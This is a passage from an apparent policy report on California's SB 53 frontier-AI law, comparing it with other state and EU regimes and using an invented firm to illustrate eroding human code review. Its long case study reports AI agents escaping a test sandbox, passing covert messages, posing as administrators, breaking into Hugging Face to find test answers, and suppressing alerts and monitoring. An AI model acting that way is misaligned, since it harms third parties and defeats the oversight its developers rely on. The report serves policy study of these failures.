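Even Cal OES may receive fewer incident reports in future. It can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rules then meets the state requirement, even if those rules do not require it to report anything to California. The summaries would probably continue, because the duty to send them is in a different section of the act.

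### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for violating these rules. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. It applies if a large frontier developer fails to send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or does not comply with its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

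The Assembly analysis puts the maximum fine before the late amendments at $10 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover an omission, the expected fine is $100,000. Delaying a major model for a week could easily cost more than that. A scandal would also cost more than the fine, so the penalty is not the only reason to comply.

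Developers may be more candid with Cal OES because, unlike a bank examiner, it cannot order changes under SB 53. Still, an honest summary might reveal that a developer had violated its own framework, for which the Attorney General could sue.

The act also excuses a developer's false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This seems fair, but it means a company whose managers sincerely believe they are still in charge can tell the state so without risking a fine.

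### The first year at Cal OES

Cal OES takes both kinds of report through a secure online portal, linked from the page for its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The center shares information about cyber threats with other organizations. According to its founding statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, its members include the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the US Department of Homeland Security and the University of California. Membership alone does not entitle them to see AI reports, and the need-to-know rule should keep most of them from seeing the summaries.

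The Governor's proposal for 2026–27 includes 1,914 positions at Cal OES, according to a March 2026 California Senate budget document, in divisions ranging from homeland security to disaster recovery. The number of staff who work on AI does not appear to be public, nor does the number of reports the agency has received. Before the law took effect, Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state's 2025 report on frontier AI, told CalMatters that the law's practical impact would depend heavily on implementation and enforcement.

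The law's first real test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An agency spokesperson added that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

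Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which is responsible for the law, and the law had been in effect for more than seven months. Cal OES could have given a general picture of compliance without revealing any secrets, for example by publishing how many summaries had arrived and how many were late.

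KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, also asked how often models have escaped control at companies that chose not to disclose it, a question nobody in government could answer.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) is the fullest outside guide to putting the law into practice. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. By that standard, the confidential half of the law relies heavily on trust and includes very little verification.

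They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. This duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition kept the Hugging Face intrusion out of the reporting system.

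The Carnegie report treats triage, the sorting of incoming information by urgency, as another of these early decisions. There may be little to sort at present, but that could change quickly if lawmakers lowered the threshold. If Anthropic had to report even 1% of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week, Cal OES would receive 1,000 reports a week. An official who spent half an hour on each would read 80 in a 40-hour week, so the state would need about 13 people just to read the reports from one company.

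Such readers also need to understand AI development. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at Cal OES, so the agency has at least one person who has studied these problems closely.

### Could the reports reveal drift?

Tennick Labs, an invented company, is a large frontier developer. In January its engineers read 80% of the code changes that its AI agents make to the systems for training new models. The agents produce more code every month, and the share that engineers read falls to 50% by April, 25% by July and 5% by October. Agents check the rest. Nobody has decided that people should stop reviewing the code, and no harm has resulted.

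Tennick has no critical safety incident to report. No one was hurt, and its agents did the checks they were told to do, so they deceived nobody. The public has noticed nothing, and the yearly report will not include Tennick.

The internal-use summaries are due even when nothing has gone wrong. If each one included the share of changes that a person had read, an official would see it fall from 80 percent to 50, 25 and then 5, and would probably call the company. But Tennick doesn't have to include that figure, because its duty concerns catastrophic risk. Its risk team may honestly write four times that the risk from internal use remains low. If Tennick has chosen to report once a year, the official gets only one summary and has nothing to compare it with.

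Code that no person has read could contain a flaw that lets a later model escape control, which is one of the routes to catastrophe in the act's definition. A careful risk team might see this and mention the decline in human review in Tennick's summary. But the team works for Tennick, and may have become used to the decline along with everyone else.

Employees can also report a company to the Attorney General for failing to comply with its own published framework, which is a violation of SB 53, without having to show any danger of catastrophe. Suppose Tennick's framework promises that a person will review every change to its training systems, and by October the company is breaking that promise. An engineer could report this, but only because the promise is specific. If the framework promised "appropriate human oversight" instead, a violation would be much harder to show, and a company that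 fears enforcement has a strong reason to use such vague wording.

The vetoed predecessor of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, according to Mission Local. An auditor might have asked Tennick for the review figures directly, instead of relying on an insider to volunteer them.

Since the Hugging Face intrusion, some proposals have aimed to widen the law. OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill, asked California in August 2026 to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company defines such an incident as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition would cover a break-in at another company but not anything that has happened at Tennick. Quiroz-Gutierrez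 (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that the added costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition.

State officials went further in November. After consulting Cal OES and a group of outside experts, they recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and transparency into automated AI research and development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. Transparency about automated research would do the most to expose a case like Tennick's, because a company would have to disclose how much of its research is done by agents, and how much of it people still check, without waiting for an accident.

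## What AI laws make public and what they hold back

Besides confidential reports to Cal OES, SB 53 requires developers to publish online how they manage catastrophic risk and to do what they have promised there. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Under the European Union's rules, regulators see far more than the public does. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

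### The public half of SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), available online from AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, ranging from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased model weights. Two of the topics relate to drift. The developer must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

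Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and contact details. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers that already publish a long technical document with each model, usually called a system card, can include the report in it.

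SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The wording doesn't limit the ban to official documents, so a blog post or an interview could count.

The transparency report requirement has a gap that matters a good deal for drift. A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to third parties, and sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore keep its best model to itself and use it to write and check code all year without publishing a report on it. The company's promises about internal use are public, but its summaries of internal risk go only to Cal OES.

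Tennick Labs is the invented developer whose engineers went from reading 80% of their agents' code changes to reading 5%. An outsider could study every document that SB 53 makes public about the company and find nothing wrong. Tennick would describe its approach to internal risk in its framework, and its report on the model it released in June would discuss whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. The law does not require Tennick to mention in either document how much code a person has read.

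### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. All three states use the same definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident.

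| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Computing threshold | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Extra duties above | $500 million in revenue | $500 million | $500 million | No revenue test |
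| Public: risk framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Summary, in some cases |
| Public: at release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Summary of training data; summary of the model report, in some cases |
| Public: audit | None | None | Summary and redacted report, every year | None |
| Regulator: incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
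| Regulator: regular reports | Summaries of internal-use risk | Summaries of internal-use risk | Summaries of internal-use risk | Full framework and full model reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

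The version of New York's law that passed the legislature in June 2025 was much harsher than the final one, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it into line with California's law.

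Some differences remain, and most of them favor people reading the frameworks. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in the framework, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, so the office may be able to spell out what "in detail" means. The department also supervises banks, so the office will have colleagues with long experience of reading companies' private files, which California lacked when it sent its reports to an emergency agency.

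A developer needs the New York office's agreement to replace the three-month schedule for its internal-use summaries, and the office may share those summaries with other agencies. A developer that chooses to follow an equivalent federal incident rule must still send the state copies of its reports. The office will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required ownership statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). This disclosure is modest, but California has no such list, and anyone checking whether companies comply first needs their names. New York's RAISE Act, however, has no whistleblower provisions.

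Illinois has the strongest publishing rules of the three. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. It must report any material deviation from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also get the redacted copy, so they learn no more from the audit report than the public does.

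An auditor at Tennick would have a good chance of finding the fall in human review if Tennick's framework promised such review. The audit covers whether Tennick complies with the law, including its duty to follow the framework, but not whether it follows its founders' wishes.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. Of the three states' rules, this comes closest to the standard format that lets economists compare thousands of banks. The act's framework and audit requirements start in 2028, but it sets no start date for the transparency reports, so developers may have to summarize assessments made under their frameworks a year before Illinois requires them to have frameworks.

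Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a national standard because developers will operate in all three states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

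The European Union relies more on the regulator. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Commission can also designate smaller models case by case. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data, but there are some exemptions from the other documentation duties, mostly for open-source models.

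Developers of the riskiest models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories send the EU's AI Office their full risk framework and a full report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Brookings therefore considers California more aggressive about making safety information public. That is fair, though EU officials should learn much more from a full model report than Californians do from a summary.

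The European incident rules also cover more than California's. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas a California developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. But the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they probably would not cover a model that Tennick used only for its own research in California.

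### The federal scheme

No federal law requires frontier developers to publish a risk framework or send one to a regulator. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, though its title suggests that voluntary access can work much like a license. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

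In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Federal testers who examine a model directly may learn more about it than any state official, but people outside government cannot tell whether the testers look for the right things or what they do when they find a problem.

Even thorough testing of a model would reveal little about drift in its developer's practices. A month of testing Tennick's newest model might show that it could hide flaws in code, but not that Tennick's engineers had stopped looking for such flaws.

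### What outsiders have caught by reading

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards for such models, to prevent deception or the sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

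In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. On its reading, the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and in-house experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

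The Midas Project's detection work was impressive. It made its accusation within about a week of the release, far sooner than most bank examiners would have acted, and it needed only to compare two public documents.

Outsiders could argue about what the framework meant, but they could not settle the dispute because whether the model had long-range autonomy depended on tests that OpenAI ran itself. The company had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy measures. The Midas Project could only reply that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

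The dispute also tests how SB 53 works. The act excuses false statements made in good faith but not breaches of a framework, so much depends on what OpenAI's framework required. If the new safety report changed those requirements, OpenAI arguably owed the public a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can take the question to court, and his office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Six months later, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee still found it unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, so the accusation had evidently not led to a public answer.

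It is easier to notice that a document is missing than to show that one is wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reported that in 2025 dozens of British lawmakers accused Google of violating its AI safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the details of its safety tests. Anyone could check the timing by comparing the dates.

Public statements can also give a court a reason to demand private documents. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over what *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, calls deceptive practices. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes the conflict between the company's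 public safety messages and documented outcomes as a central theme of the complaint. If the case goes forward, the state's lawyers can ask for internal records that the public does not see.

| Published item | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Whether a promise has changed or disappeared since the last version | Whether staff keep the promise |
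| Transparency report | Whether it came out on time and fits the framework | How the company ran its tests |
| Illinois audit summary, from 2028 | Whether the auditor reported a material deviation | What the redacted passages contain |
| Voluntary figures on AI's share of the work | Whether the number is rising | How the company counted |

### Companies' scores for openness

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators to measure how much they publish. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, its properties and release, and its use and effects. The team invited companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information itself for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI.

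The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

The fall from 58 may not be entirely due to companies disclosing less, because the team rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies it had never scored before. The new companies cannot explain why Meta dropped 29 points and Mistral 37, although the new questions might. Some of the decline certainly does reflect less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

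The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, so the disclosures it covers were mostly voluntary. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a model had seen some of the answers.

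A reader would learn little about drift even from a perfect score on the index, because the indicators mainly concern models and their supply chains. Tennick could publish every detail of its training data while its agents approved one another's work. Comparing companies this way also takes a lot of work. The team spent a year on thirteen companies, and although AI agents helped to find information, people had to review each item by hand.

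### The figure closest to drift

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. No law required this estimate, which bears more directly on drift than any other published number. It measures the first of the four signs at Larkfield, the share of work led by AI, at a real company.

Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may be biased toward work like their own. Readers can partly test for this with the February figure. Suppose the rater wrongly credits Claude with a fixed share of the work that people led. In February people led nearly all of the work, and the published figure was still under 1%, so the error rate must have been about 1% or less. Such errors cannot explain a rise to 26% unless the error rate also rose sharply, which might happen if a newer model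 took over the rating or the tasks changed.

Errors in the other direction are harder to rule out. If the rater recognized only half of the work that Claude led, the true share in August would have been about 52%. An outsider would need a sample of the underlying tasks to check whether this happened.

Even an exact figure would leave out the most important fact about oversight, which is how carefully people review the work. Anthropic defines "led" on the assumption that people supervise and approve the work, so the figure would stay at 26% even if supervisors began approving everything in a few seconds, as the loan officers did at Wexcombe National Bank.

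The number is still useful because journalists and officials can ask why it rose so quickly and who decided that it should. A sudden halt in publication would also be informative. But Anthropic can stop publishing the figure or redefine "led" whenever it likes. Other developers have no duty to produce a comparable figure, so readers cannot tell whether 26% is high for the industry.

### Vague promises

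Critics of mandatory publication expect companies to write legalistic reports. Brookings lists as an open question whether transparency reports under SB 53 will contain meaningful information or drift toward boilerplate. Research on banking gives some reason for concern, since Kleymenova and Tomy found more boilerplate in enforcement orders once regulators had to publish them.

SB 53 gives companies an extra reason to be vague, since the attorney general can enforce a specific promise much more easily than a vague one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's floor as very low. He says a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed.

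Legislators can raise that floor. New York already requires a description "in detail," and two bills there would go further. One, according to the bill tracker Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), would have the new state office set minimum standards for frameworks. The other, which the New York State Assembly (2026) received on July 29, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the developer had complied, identify where the framework needed more clarity and detail, and identify any public statements by the developer that were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. Vague promises would no longer be safe for developers, because the verifier would have to point them out.

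California still has some room to act under its existing law. In a Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also describe the level of detail in frameworks as one of the state's important early decisions.

The duty to publish changes also gives readers some protection. A company that weakens a specific promise has to post the new version and justify the change, and anyone who kept the old version can compare the two. This doesn't help if the promise was vague from the beginning, which is one reason to read the first versions closely.

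The objection applies to confidential reports too. Journalists and rivals can see and criticize an empty published framework, but not an empty summary that a company files confidentially with Cal OES.

Whether reports go to regulators or the public, the best way to prevent vagueness is probably to require specific numbers, such as the share of code changes that a person has read. A number is harder to make vague than a promise of appropriate oversight, though this one would not show how carefully the person read the changes.

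## A test case: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment built to keep them off the internet. They got out and searched for the test's answers, first on another outside service and then on Hugging Face's servers.

The intrusion did limited damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers also use.

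Few AI incidents are as well documented as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26 together with the technical report, gives dates for what people inside the company saw. Readers can use those dates to check how the confidential and public channels performed in this case.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
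|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI sees some of this |
| June 27 | An alert leads to a hacking test whose agents are probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents knock out an internal service | Incident leaders, who are unaware of the agents' messages or their significance |
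| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | The same people |
| July 9 to 13 | Agents break into outside systems, including Hugging Face's from July 11 | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 19 | An alert reveals agents loose in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
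| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full account | Everyone, now including the signs from late May |

OpenAI had 54 days between May 26, when agents first got onto the internet this way, and the alert of July 19. Staff noticed a good deal in that time, and on June 27 the on-call responders even worked out that agents were using an internal service to pass messages to one another. The people in charge of the July 5 incident either did not know this or did not see why it mattered. They closed the routes they had found, and testing resumed.

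OpenAI admits that weak escalation contributed to the intrusion. It has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had been in place on June 27, it might have stopped the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's security team detected the intruders without help from OpenAI and was already containing the damage when the companies made contact. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own agents had finished the attack four days earlier. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

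The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a less favorable account of the discovery. It says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. The two accounts may refer to different things, since the July 19 alert showed that agents were loose inside OpenAI, and the July 20 exchange showed where else they had been.

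OpenAI could have noticed sooner. It already had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. By its own estimate, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what had happened.

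The intrusion was an accident with a date and a cause, but the weeks before it look more like drift. When OpenAI went back through its records, it found that unauthorized messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. Such out-of-bounds actions were one of the signs an outsider might have counted at Larkfield. People at OpenAI saw parts of the behavior, judged each part tolerable or fixable, and carried on, though nobody decided that agents should be free to talk to one another. Slow communication between busy teams, a problem much older than AI agents, could also explain all of this.

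### Why the law required no report

On August 10, Cal OES said the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. That was clearly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

OpenAI had certainly lost control of its agents, and the agents had reached deep into the company's research systems. But because nobody was hurt, the incident fits neither the loss-of-control category nor the compromised-weights category.

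The intrusion fit the law's definition of a catastrophe except in the scale of harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition lists both kinds of conduct. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defenses. His request was not an estimate of the loss, but even that sum is a tenth of the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

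Deception is the only one of the four that a lawyer could seriously argue about, because it requires no injury. Some agents passed themselves off as authorized administrators of an OpenAI system, which might count as a deceptive technique against the developer's controls. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself wrote that its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient, which favors reporting. But these agents were after test answers, which has only a remote connection to catastrophe.

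Cal OES gave its answer 16 days before OpenAI published the details about May and June. Unless OpenAI had told the agency more privately, officials were judging the event on little more than the July announcements.

Even if the break-in had qualified, the report would not have been due until after the public announcement on July 21. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, the 15-day deadline was August 4. New York's 72-hour limit, had it been in force, would have expired on July 23.

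A 15-day deadline counted from July 5 falls on July 20, one day before the announcement, while one counted from May 26 falls on June 10, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A report on June 10 could have prevented the attack if someone competent had read it and pressed OpenAI to act. But in late May the agents had only broken rules inside a research environment, without causing injury or catastrophe, and SB 53 does not treat that as an incident.

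The confidential summaries of internal-use risk are a possible exception, because developers must send them even when nothing has gone wrong. On the default three-month schedule, OpenAI would have sent one around the end of June. But the leaders of the July 5 response had not heard about the signs from late May, so whoever wrote the summary probably hadn't either.

### What the announcement set off

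On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly calling on OpenAI to explain how the hack had happened. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating. A company spokesperson then promised a technical report but gave no date. On July 25, Delangue posted that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details so that others in the industry could study them.

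On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to disclose that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, as well as a few accounts in other tests. The company said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. The full report followed on August 26, 36 days after the original announcement. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

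Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the model behind most of the attack never left the company's research program. Outsiders can get basic facts like this wrong, and a regulator with access to the files would be less likely to do so.

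Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google each confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

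Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the announcement led other developers to search their own records or to admit what they had already found. It also suggests that the same kind of failure had gone unnoticed or unreported at several companies at once. A regulator that received a confidential report from OpenAI could have asked the other developers to check, but the public announcement may have prompted them to do so without a request.

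Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on August 22 that OpenAI also wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident centers on break-ins at other organizations. It closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion but would not have covered the agents' messages in May, and a definition modeled on one incident tends to miss those that look different.

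According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, and signing the narrower law instead.

### The Attorney General's case

Within weeks of Cal OES's finding that the break-in required no report, Attorney General Rob Bonta began to treat it as a possible violation of the law. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

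Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The complaint's caption cites two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires the state to show that anyone was injured, a requirement that prevented it from using most of SB 53.

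The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and removed their safeguards for testing, while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The Attorney General also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's published promises are central to the case, as they are in Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT, because it would have been harder to accuse the company of misleading the public if it had made no such promises.

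The state wants the court to end the practices and to order the defendants to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the practices. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

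According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the plaintiff has an incentive to make the number look bad. But no published document had given the total, and Cal OES had no power to ask for it.

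Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri described OpenAI's response since July as "extensive and transparent", citing the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

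The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google give some support to the first part of that reply. They do not rebut the charge that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, because a company can wrongly describe a risk that everyone shares.

Bonta also relied on OpenAI's later publications. According to Boone, the complaint cites the company's October report that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that found models harder to supervise as they become more capable. Outsiders would need this kind of information to detect drift, but it became evidence against the company that published it. As Prescott's argument about banks implies, a developer with an embarrassing finding now has another reason to keep it private. Staying silent is also risky, however, since the state accuses OpenAI of disclosing too few incidents as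 well.

### Publicity, or a better threshold

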